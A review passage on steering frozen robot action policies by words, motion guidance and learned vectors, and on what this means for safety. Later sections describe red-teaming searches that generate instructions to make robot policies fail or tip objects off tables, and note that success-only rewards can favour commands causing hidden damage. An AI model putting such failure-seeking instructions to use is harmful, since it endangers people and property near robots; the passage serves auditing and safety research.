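Park and colleagues suspect that the training data keeps models from benefiting from spoken or written corrections. In most robot datasets, one sentence labels the whole recording while the arm approaches, grasps and carries the object. A network trained on such data can learn to use the sentence only to identify the task and to rely on the camera images for everything else. Some models gave the correction as much attention as the task instruction and still didn't benefit from it, so a lack of attention inside the network doesn't explain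 the failure.

These results seem to conflict with the closed-loop gains that Jeong and colleagues report for their language feedback policy, but the two studies changed the text in different ways. The language feedback policy replaces the instruction with commands such as "pick up the green cube", which name a smaller task without describing how to move and use wording already tested on the policy. Jeong and colleagues' tasks also had several stages, whereas Park and colleagues used short pick-and-place tasks that leave little to divide up. Together, the studies suggest that new commands in the middle of a task help when they name something the policy has learned as a task. "Move left" can also work, as it did in PALO, but its designers had put such phrases into the training data.

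### Undoing a half-finished task

The right command can also arrive too late. RoboThink therefore has the robot retrace its motion before it follows a corrected instruction. Zhang and colleagues do this by running the robot's past commands in reverse order with the opposite sign, which needs no training and works with a frozen policy. The table shows success rates on the corrected request.

| Correction after three chunks | Policy | New instruction only | Retrace, then new instruction |
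|---|---|---|---|
| Different task | Fast-WAM | 7% | 91% |
| Different task | Cosmos Policy | 20% | 100% |
| Different object, same task | Fast-WAM | 71% | 100% |
| Different object, same task | Cosmos Policy | 47% | 100% |

Changing only the object ("the milk, not the butter") did less damage, presumably because the arm moves towards either one in much the same way. Both policies in the table are world action models, and the team did not report this test for a VLA.

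When the robot has misheard the request, success depends on when it retraces its movement. The vision-language model that watches the robot has the true request and rewrites the instruction. Fast-WAM succeeded in 56% of episodes when the robot retraced only after this model had reported that the robot was doing the wrong task, and in 96% when it retraced as soon as the model first replaced the misheard instruction. Retracing after every rewrite would undo correct movement, because some rewrites only put the user's request more plainly.

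Running the commands backwards returns the arm to its starting position but doesn't put back objects the arm has pushed over or undo a pour. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation. Their corrections also came early, after about 30 control steps, so it is unclear how well the method would work when a task is nearly complete.

### A separate channel for feedback on motion

Sometimes the policy's plan is correct but the arm doesn't carry it out. Zhang and colleagues simulated this with a drift, a fixed offset added to every motion command, like one a badly calibrated joint might cause. If the drift pushes the hand to the left, the useful advice is "push right, slightly". A vision-language model can work this out by comparing the motion the policy commanded with the motion the arm made.

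Fast-WAM could not use this advice when it was in the prompt. With a random drift in each episode, appending the advice to the instruction cut success from 42% to 16%. The policy's planned motion shifted the same way even when the advice was reversed. Without drift, a 38-word note with no useful content lowered success from 96% to 51%, which resembles the collapse that appended text caused in the TOWN-VLA tests.

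RoboThink sends the feedback through a separate channel. Like many recent policies, Fast-WAM has a large part that interprets the images and a smaller part, the action module, that computes the motion. The large part still receives only the plain instruction, while the action module receives the instruction and the feedback as two separately marked pieces of text.

The action module has to learn what the feedback means. The team ran the policy on training tasks with various drifts, and the vision-language model estimated each drift. The robot then executed the policy's planned chunk with the estimate subtracted:

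a′ = a − δ̂

Here a is the planned chunk, δ̂ the estimated drift and a′ the corrected chunk, which also became the training target. With only these examples, the module could learn the right motion from the situation and ignore the text. So in half of the training examples, the team replaced the original feedback with feedback about an invented drift and changed the target to match, so that the same picture required different motions depending on the text. Adding these examples raised the success rate from 47% to 82% under a constant drift and from 56% to 80% under a random one.

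This part of RoboThink no longer leaves the whole policy frozen. Training changes the action module, which has about a billion parameters in Fast-WAM, and only the larger remaining part of the policy stays fixed. A user who can only send text and images to a policy cannot do this. The table shows results for the complete system on LIBERO tasks held out of the feedback training.

| Fast-WAM | Constant drift | Random drift | No drift |
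|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no feedback | 9% | 42% | 96% |
| Frozen, feedback added to the prompt | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Trained action module, separate channel | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Frozen, estimated drift subtracted from the motion | 84% | 93% | 93% |

The last row matters to anyone who wants to keep the policy frozen, because subtracting the vision-language model's estimate directly from the motion worked about as well as the trained channel. Subtraction is simpler, but it requires knowing that the fault is a fixed offset and how the policy's output numbers map to movements. The trained channel could in principle carry advice about other problems, but the evidence for that is limited. When a downward force acted on the hand while it held an object, the channel raised success from 41% to 59%, and subtraction reached 56%.

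The same recipe worked on a VLA, GR00T N1.7. Its success rate under a random drift rose from 24% to 70%, but its success rate without drift fell from 98% to 89%. All of these experiments were in simulation.

A reasoning model can also control the arm directly. When GPT-6 Astra wrote short control programs for the robot and observed the results, it succeeded in 78% of episodes under a constant drift and 84% under a random one, close to RoboThink's rates. Its successes took a median of 2.1 minutes, compared with 55 seconds for RoboThink. On two-arm tasks, it succeeded in 45% and 36% of episodes, compared with 73% and 48% for RoboThink.

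### Acting on the motion instead of the text

Several methods keep every weight fixed and change how the policy's motion comes about. Two of them use the fact that flow-matching policies refine random numbers into a motion in a series of steps. At each step the policy computes a direction v in which to move the numbers, and the method adds a push towards better motions:

v̂ = v + λ · ∇R(a)

R is a score for the motion a, ∇R(a) is the change in the motion that raises the score fastest, and λ sets the strength of the push.

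*VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gets the score from a vision-language model. The system marks important points on the objects in three dimensions. The model then divides the task into stages and writes a small program that scores motions for each stage, for example by the distance from the gripper to a cup handle. If progress is poor, the system steers the policy more strongly. On a physical arm asked to move a mug it had never seen, π0.5 scored 0% alone and 40% with VLS. These percentages include half credit for grasping the right object, so the share of completed tasks may be lower.

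Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Action Flow*, learn the score from experience. They run the frozen policy 40 times on a task and train a small critic network to predict from the images, the arm's position and a proposed chunk whether the task will succeed. The resulting corrections are only about 3% to 5% of the typical difference between two motions the policy generates for the same situation, but on three tasks they raised success by 25 points. Corrections of the same size in random directions lowered it by 13. Before freezing the policy, the team had fine-tuned it on 40 demonstrations of each task, so the method improved skills that the policy partly had.

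DREAMSTEER, the system that drew several motions from π0, adds eight fixed movements, such as "up" or "close the gripper", to the five sampled chunks without changing the refinement steps. For each of the 13 candidates, a trained network called a world model predicts what the cameras will see after the motion. A second network rates how far each predicted result advances the instruction, and the arm executes the highest-rated candidate. The fixed movements never completed a task by themselves, but adding them raised success from 43% to 66%, probably because they move the gripper the last few centimetres when the policy stalls near an object. Choosing at random among the same candidates never succeeded. Cui and colleagues found that the system also reached for the object named in the instruction more often, in 56% of trials instead of 39%.

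Chan and Kao let a person steer π0-FAST with arrow keys. The policy generates each motion as a sequence of tokens, with the rough shape of the movement first and the fine detail later. When the user presses a key, the system converts that direction into tokens that start the sequence, and the policy generates the rest. With one inserted token, the arm went to the intended block in 38% of trials, and with two it did so in every trial. Seven users then helped the robot put a banana in a drawer and close the drawer. Chan and Kao did not compare this with driving the arm entirely by hand, so it is unknown how much the policy contributed to the success.

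The table shows what each method needs and its main result. The tests used different policies and tasks, so the gains are not comparable.

| Method | Access to the policy | Other needs | Success without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLS | Each refinement step | Depth camera, vision-language model | 23.7% to 36.8%, simulated tasks with changed goals or positions |
| Guided Action Flow | Each refinement step | 40 rollouts and a critic per task | 60.0% to 82.5%, six physical tasks |
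| DREAMSTEER | Sampled motions only | World model, rating model, 13 seconds per decision | 23.8% to 66.3%, unfamiliar objects on a physical arm |
| Token steering | The action tokens as the policy writes them | A person at the keyboard | 10.0% to 72.5%, physical drawer task |

DREAMSTEER needs the least access but has the longest delay. The arm waits 13 seconds for every five control steps, although DREAMSTEER's developers expect to cut this by evaluating the candidates in parallel.

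### Learned prompt vectors

Learned vectors can replace words in a prompt. In the experiment on a frozen π0.5 described earlier, from *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, whether these vectors worked depended on their position.

On a pick-and-place task, the policy alone succeeded 5.0% of the time. Placing vectors only alongside the images and the instruction did no better, at 1.7%. The training loss comes from the action module, and placing vectors there as well raised success to 23.3%. The table compares the vectors with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small sets of additional weights throughout the network. Each figure comes from 60 rollouts.

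| Task | Frozen π0.5 | Learned vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an object from counter to cabinet | 5.0% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Turn on a tap | 5.0% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Open a drawer | 30.0% | 21.7% | 78.3% |

On the tasks where the policy nearly always failed, vectors with about 49,000 learned numbers did as well as LoRA with 26.5 million weights. The paper attributes the vectors' lower success rate on the drawer task to the fixed change they make to the input. Because that change affects every situation, it can replace behaviour that already worked with an imitation of ten demonstrations. The drop from 18 successes to 13 could be due to chance, but the gap between the vectors and LoRA is much too large to be chance. Stopping the training early raised the vectors' success to 45.0%, but the researchers had picked the stopping point using one of the three sets of runs behind that figure.

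The paper suggests using such vectors as a test. If no learned prompt improves a task, the model lacks the knowledge and better phrasing won't help. But the first set of vectors failed at pick-and-place, which the policy could sometimes do when the vectors were placed better, so a failed test may not mean that the knowledge is missing.

Fitting the vectors requires computing gradients through the whole model, so it works for open weights but not for a policy behind an interface that returns only motions. *TTT-VLA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs no demonstrations at deployment, but the policy has to be trained together with a prompt vector from the start. During training, the vector also helps the network predict the position of the robot's gripper from the images. The gripper's actual position is available at deployment, so the robot can check these predictions without any reward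 and adjust only the vector. On simulated WidowX tasks, the ordinary π0.5 had a success rate of 51.1%. Training with the vector raised this to 63.5%, and adjusting the vector at deployment raised it to 67.4%.

### Policies that accept more kinds of command

Someone who has the weights can instead train the policy to respond to a wider range of commands, and then freeze it again. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues did this for the steerable policies described earlier. The method only adds descriptions to existing recordings, so it needs no new ones. Park and colleagues object that a policy trained this way carries out the forms of command it has seen but does not interpret free-form advice.

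π0.7, a newer model in the series that includes π0 and π0.5, accepts more than sentences. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe how it also takes labels for qualities such as the speed of a movement, and pictures of the goal. Such inputs can express things that are awkward to put into words.

Park and colleagues tested how much new labels can help. They divided 43,771 WidowX recordings into segments and had a language model write a sentence about the robot's movement in each, producing 272,662 sentences. They trained the five VLAs from their earlier tests on these sentences, and trained a second copy of each on the original labels for just as long. With the new labels, the arm moved further in the direction named by a correction in about 84% of cases, compared with about 53% for the second copies. Constant advice during the task lowered success by 2 points instead of 13. Corrections recovered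 12.1% of failed rollouts, twice the rate of the second copies, but a plain retry still did slightly better at 14.4%.

Robots can complete many simulated tasks without the advice, so the team also built SIMPLER-IN, a benchmark in which only the instruction contains the information the robot needs. In one task, a transparent barrier that the cameras can't see blocks one side of a carrot, and the instruction names the open side. In the other two, the instruction specifies which end of the carrot to grasp and which half of a towel to put a spoon on.

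None of the models followed these instructions reliably. In every successful rollout of the barrier task, the gripper passed over the barrier. When the VLAs trained on the new sentences picked up the carrot, they used the correct end 35% of the time, and when they placed the spoon, they used the correct half of the towel 44% of the time. A policy that ignored the instruction would get 50% on each. The new sentences mostly describe directions of movement and rarely mention part of an object or a side from which to approach it. To make a robot grasp the green end on request, someone would probably have to label the recordings with the end that the gripper took.

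## What does control through words mean for safety when the policy is opaque?

Language steering is attractive for safety as well as for success rates because anyone can read a command such as "put the black bowl on the plate", unlike a learned prompt vector or a correction to the random numbers that the policy turns into a motion. A system can store every command, and a person or a program can check it before the arm moves. If a command looks doubtful, the system can send the policy the original instruction instead. The weights stay fixed, so the robot runs the same network that engineers tested.

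Zhou and colleagues designed TOWN-VLA around these properties. For each rollout it records which stored demonstrations it retrieved, their scores, why it rejected any of them, and a hash of the text the policy received. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing one character changes the code. After an accident, an investigator could establish exactly which words reached the policy, but would find it much harder to establish why those words led to that motion, because the policy is opaque. People can inspect its billions of weights but can't tell from them what the robot will do.

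### What a reader can predict from a command

A person who finds "turn on the stove" in a log cannot tell that π0.5 nearly always failed with this wording and succeeded with "fire up the stove". Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, found similar cases when they asked OpenVLA to pick up a drink can. It succeeded with "Grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" but failed with "Use your gripper to gently grasp the can". They saw no clear pattern in the failures.

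A search over wordings adds to the problem because it identifies the command that scores best but not why it does. That command may describe the scene well, or it may happen to trigger a motion that the policy learned for something else. If so, the command could send the arm to the wrong place as soon as someone moves the objects.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, show how strongly some policies tie motions to places. They recorded a policy's internal activations during one task and inserted them into the same policy while giving it a different scene and instruction. π0.5 repeated the motion of the first task in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. In tests on a physical arm, they moved the target block 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording. In all 50 rollouts the arm went to the block's old position, where it picked up whichever block was there or closed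 on empty air. These tests overrode the policy's normal processing, but *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found that π0.5 also tends to go to remembered places under ordinary instructions. The logged command would be the same whether the arm was looking for the block or replaying a motion.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, seem to find less sensitivity to wording. They altered the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and measured the error in the motions that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 predicted. Using synonyms or more general words, or naming an object that wasn't in the scene, changed the error comparatively little. Reversing "left" and "right" or deleting the instruction changed it a lot.

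This is compatible with the stove result. Wulff and Cangelosi averaged over single predictions, while Watts and Cui searched for the most extreme pairs of phrases and ran whole rollouts, in which small errors can build up. A policy can be insensitive to most rewordings and still react badly to a few, which matter most for safety. The result for missing objects is also a warning, because if a command names something that isn't on the table, the arm may move much as it would have anyway.

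### What a fixed policy and a fallback preserve

A steering model may select policies that engineers did not test, even though the network's weights stay fixed. Shodiev and colleagues describe each command as in effect selecting a different policy from the frozen network, so tests with the standard instructions cover only the policies that those instructions select.

One way to limit this problem is to restrict the commands. SARL chooses from a stored list of at most 100, so developers could test each one on the robot in the situations where it will operate. They couldn't do this for VLA Grounder, which writes a new sentence for each scene. TOWN-VLA is in between, since its commands have a fixed form but can name any object and target.

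Falling back to the original instruction has a similar limit. Zhou and colleagues compare their system with runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches a learned controller and, when it seems unsafe, switches to a simpler one that engineers trust. TOWN-VLA has no second controller, so when it restores the original instruction, the same opaque policy keeps moving the arm, with whatever risks it had before steering. The conformal guarantee of Jeong and colleagues likewise only compares steering with the original instruction and does not limit how often the robot breaks something.

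### Who checks the translation?

Steering also puts a model between the person and the robot to reword the person's instructions. In one of Shodiev and colleagues' examples, the robot does better on "put champagne glass on plate" when the command calls the object "the tall white glass". The reworded command is accurate only if the model has identified the right glass.

A program that compares two texts can't check whether they describe the same object. TOWN-VLA's checker uses only the text, not the camera images, so it is predictable and easy to audit but can't determine whether a tall white glass is a champagne glass. A vision-language model can use the images, but it may make the same mistakes as the translator, as Shodiev and colleagues acknowledge about their own audit.

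Suppose a person asks for the vitamins and the translator picks the wrong bottle, writing "pick up the white bottle on the left". Filters that screen the request and the command for dangerous content would not catch the mistake, because neither text contains any. Someone would have to compare the request, the command and the picture to find it. A system could store all three and, for risky objects, show the person which bottle it has chosen before the arm moves.

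### Can words make the robot stop?

A VLA always outputs a motion, so it can decline a request only if it was trained to keep still. Removing the instruction doesn't stop it either. In tests by Grant and colleagues, π0.5 still succeeded in 62% of rollouts in LIBERO's spatial group with a blank instruction. It succeeded in only 6% on LIBERO-Goal, but a robot that fails a task may still be moving. Negative commands are unlikely to be reliable because they are rare in the training data.

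Karnik and colleagues tested whether a robot would decline hazardous requests. They had GPT-4o write instructions meant to make objects fall off a table and gave them to 3D-Diffuser, a simulated robot policy smaller than most VLAs. In their examples, the robot carried out the instructions. Objects also fell after neutral instructions, such as one to rotate a blue object by ten degrees while keeping it in place. These four examples don't establish how often this happens, but the neutral cases show that screening instructions can't prevent all such accidents.

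In a steering system, the language model that writes the commands can decline a hazardous request before any text reaches the policy. Refusal in Jeong and colleagues' sense would be the wrong response to such a request, because it passes the request on unchanged. The system needs separate rules for declining a request and for refusing in their sense.

### Successes that hide damage

Jeong et al., Shodiev et al., and Hsieh et al. all train their systems on whether the robot completed the task, so a command that makes the arm slam a bottle into a shelf earns the same reward as one that makes it place the bottle gently.

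The best evidence on how often this matters comes from *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which ran 24 policies on standard simulated tasks and checked eight safety conditions. These include limits on contact force (200 newtons), on how far the robot moves other objects (5 millimetres) and on how far it tilts a carried object (15 degrees), as well as a rule against the arm hitting itself. The force limit comes from an international technical specification for robots that work near people. A rollout counts as unsafe if it breaks any condition that applies to the task. The tilt limit, for example, doesn't apply to carrying a bottle to a wine rack, which requires tilting it.

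Fifteen of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO succeeded more than 90% of the time, yet 18% to 28% of their rollouts were unsafe. In RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful rollouts broke at least one condition. The table shows some of the results as shares of all rollouts.

| Policy | Benchmark | Success | No violation | Successful but unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
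| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO | 96.6% | 77.6% | 21.4% |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% |
| π0.5 | RoboCasa-365 | 42.3% | 51.2% | 19.8% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate of the nine kitchen policies and was sixth in safety.

Some of these violations are minor, such as nudging a neighbouring object by 6 millimetres, which rarely does harm. Others may be unavoidable. On one kitchen task, every successful rollout of every policy broke a condition, so the fault may lie in the task or the thresholds. The simulator also measures brief impacts imprecisely. A small test on a physical arm checked only two of the conditions and found that 4 of 26 successful rollouts were unsafe.

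Fan and colleagues used each benchmark's own instructions, so their results don't show whether a search over commands would favour rough ones, but it could. Suppose one command succeeds in 80% of rollouts and 10% of its successes are unsafe, while another succeeds in 85% and 40% of its successes are unsafe. A search that counts all successes would pick the second command. Counting only successes without a violation gives 72% for the first command and 51% for the second. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) uses this stricter measure and calls it safe success.

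Steering a robot only to raise its success rate could also make it safer. In the data of Fan and colleagues, 58% of failed rollouts broke a safety condition, compared with 22% of successful ones. If those rates stayed the same while steering raised success from 50% to 75%, the share of unsafe rollouts would fall from 40% to 31%. But the rates might change, because much of the link between failure and unsafe behavior in these data exists because harder benchmarks have more of both.

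#### Adding safety to the reward

Anyone who runs the search in a simulator can record forces and displacements along with success. Fan and colleagues used such measurements to retrain π0.5. They collected 607 pairs of successful rollouts, each pair with one safe and one unsafe rollout from the same starting position, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Across three training runs, the average share of rollouts without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The same labels could be used to rank commands for a frozen policy, though Fan and colleagues did not test that.

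SafeVLA (2025) trains the policy by reinforcement learning with limits on the accumulated cost of violations. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that such methods often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious, because they trade safety off against success throughout training. ShieldVLA instead learns to estimate which situations are still recoverable. It trains the policy to complete the task in those situations and to recover when it is near unsafe ones. It reports a 57% lower safety cost on average and a success rate 13 percentage points above SafeVLA's. Both methods change the policy's weights, so they can't be used on a frozen policy.

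### Searching for instructions that go wrong

The search that finds good commands can also run in reverse. Karnik and colleagues describe this kind of red teaming as choosing N instructions c₁, …, c_N to minimise

Σ R(π, cᵢ) − Div(c₁, …, c_N)

R is the success of policy π under an instruction, and Div measures how different the instructions are from one another. The diversity term keeps the search from returning many versions of one bad instruction. Every instruction must describe a task that the robot was trained to do and that the scene allows.

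GPT-4o receives a picture of the scene and a short task label, such as "turn off light", and writes several sets of instructions. The system keeps the most varied set, runs the robot on it, and shows GPT-4o the instructions that failed as examples for the next round. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with 27 tasks, 3D-Diffuser succeeded 90% of the time with the benchmark's instructions and 53% with the new ones. On RLBench, whose training instructions follow fixed templates, its success rate fell from 79% to 3%. OpenVLA's success rate on the drink can task fell from 76.0% to 30.8% after a single round, with 100 instructions written for 25 starting positions. GR-1, another robot policy, also failed on many of the instructions that 3D-Diffuser failed on, so the two share some weaknesses.

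Some of the failures are hard to blame on the robot. "Pull it towards yourself" is ambiguous when the listener is an arm bolted to a table, and GPT-4o judged which requests were fair. The audit also mainly measures failure, with the falling objects as a secondary test. Newer benchmarks focus more on hazards. According to Fan and colleagues, *LIBERO-Safety* adds new tasks in which a rollout succeeds only if it is also safe, and *HazardArena* tests whether policies recognise hazards that depend on what an object is.

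An audit like this should cover the steering model as well as the frozen policy. Red teaming the policy alone finds instructions that make the robot behave badly, but it doesn't show whether the steering model would write them, or would turn a harmless request into one of them. People could also misuse this kind of search to make robots behave badly. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) surveys threats to vision-language-action models in general.

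### Checks that do not depend on the words

#### Detecting failure

*SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that estimates during a rollout whether the robot is going to fail. It reads the activations in the last layer of the policy, because these look alike in failing rollouts even when the tasks differ. In one version, a small network g turns the activations e at each moment into a number, and the score adds these up:

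s_t = Σ over τ ≤ t of σ( g(e_τ) )

The function σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, so the score can only rise. The system raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold that changes over time, and the robot can then stop or a person can take over.

On simulated tasks it had not trained on, the detector scored the failed rollout higher than the successful one in 78% of random pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond. On a physical arm, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper, events that a person would also notice.

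The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which here limits how often successful rollouts trigger an alarm but not how many failures the detector misses. New commands may also shift the activations, so a detector calibrated under ordinary instructions would need checking under the ones used for steering.

The detector also learns only from task outcomes. If a robot knocks over a salt shaker and then puts the bowl on the plate, the rollout is labelled a success in the detector's training data. Hsieh and colleagues' verifier for candidate motions has the same limitation, but it doesn't receive the instruction, so odd wording can't directly affect its output.

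#### Filters and protective stops

A safety filter examines each motion just before the arm carries it out and changes it if it breaks a rule. In a common form, the filter picks the motion a that is closest to the policy's choice a_π among those that approach an obstacle slowly enough:

minimise ‖a − a_π‖² subject to v ≤ γ · d

where v is the speed towards the obstacle, d the distance to it, and γ a constant. If γ is 1 per second, the arm may approach at 10 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres away, and at 2 centimetres per second from 2 centimetres away. The filter works the same way whatever the command was and whatever happened inside the policy.

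*VLSA* (2025) argues for such a layer. Training with penalties improves average behaviour but does not enforce any boundary while the robot is running, so safety still depends on what the model outputs. The paper therefore proposes explicit run-time constraints that need no retraining.

A filter depends on an accurate measurement of d, and it enforces only the rules that someone has written down. It can also push the robot into a position where it can no longer finish the task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* addresses this with a rule for frozen policies that screens candidate motions for predicted safety and for whether the robot can still finish the task.

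Protective stops are simpler still. The arm's controller stops the motion when a force or torque exceeds a limit, or when a person presses a button. In the LIBERO rollouts that broke a force limit, the force typically exceeded it for a single control step, about a twentieth of a second. Jeong and colleagues' language feedback policy takes several times that long to issue a command, which would arrive too late. But a carried cup that tilts too far typically stays tilted for a second or more, which leaves time for a new command.

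### Reading the policy's internals

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for parts of a policy that correspond to ideas such as "slow" or "up". A feedforward layer, one of the building blocks of these networks, computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σ over i of fᵢ(x) · wᵢ

The weights fᵢ depend on the input x, and each vector wᵢ makes certain words more likely. Häon and colleagues grouped the vectors that promote words like "slow" and set their weights to a fixed value while the policy was running, without retraining it.

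In simulation, OpenVLA's hand moved on average 28% further with the "fast" group switched on than with the "slow" group. A second test used π0-FAST on a physical arm, after the model was fine-tuned on recordings that varied in height and speed, with no labels for either. Switching on "low" produced the lowest paths, and "slow" produced the smallest movements. "High" and "fast" made little difference. The internal change had a stronger effect than adding the same word to the prompt, which fits Park and colleagues' finding that written instructions about how to move mostly don't affect policies.

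Each version had only ten rollouts. In the speed test, the arm always carried out the unmodified policy's motions while the researchers compared what the other versions would have done. Häon and colleagues warn that one group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector's meaning can change between models and tasks.

Tools for interpreting a policy can also mislead. Grant and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many simpler features, and put the reconstructed activations back into π0.5. When they averaged over the steps of an action chunk, the reconstruction was numerically accurate, but the policy's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. Wulff and Cangelosi found that a fast method for estimating which layers matter agreed closely with a slower, exact one for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. An auditor would have to validate each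 tool on the policy being audited.

### Is control without understanding enough?

One view is that safety should be judged by behaviour. Engineers can measure how often a policy succeeds and how often it breaks a safety condition, allow only tested commands, and put filters and stops between the policy and the motors. They can do all this, and obtain conformal guarantees, without knowing why a word works. Interpretability methods don't yet offer anything comparable for these policies.

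Häon and colleagues take the opposing view that the lack of insight into the mechanism is a central obstacle to using learned policies in the real world. Tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include, and Jeong and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds when deployment stops resembling the calibration data. In classical robotics, engineers can inspect the models of movement and control directly. Grant and colleagues point out that when a VLA fails, there is no principled way to find the cause other than watching what it does. The coordinate-bound motions show the risk, because a policy that goes to a stored location can pass every test in which the objects are where they were in training.

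How much the policy's opacity matters for safety seems to depend on the kind of harm. A light arm moving plastic cubes under a force limit can do little harm whatever the policy does, so testing plus a protective stop is probably enough. The vitamin example is harder, because a robot can hand over the wrong bottle without exceeding any force limit. Understanding the policy would help predict that mistake, but catching it requires only an independent check of which bottle is in the gripper.
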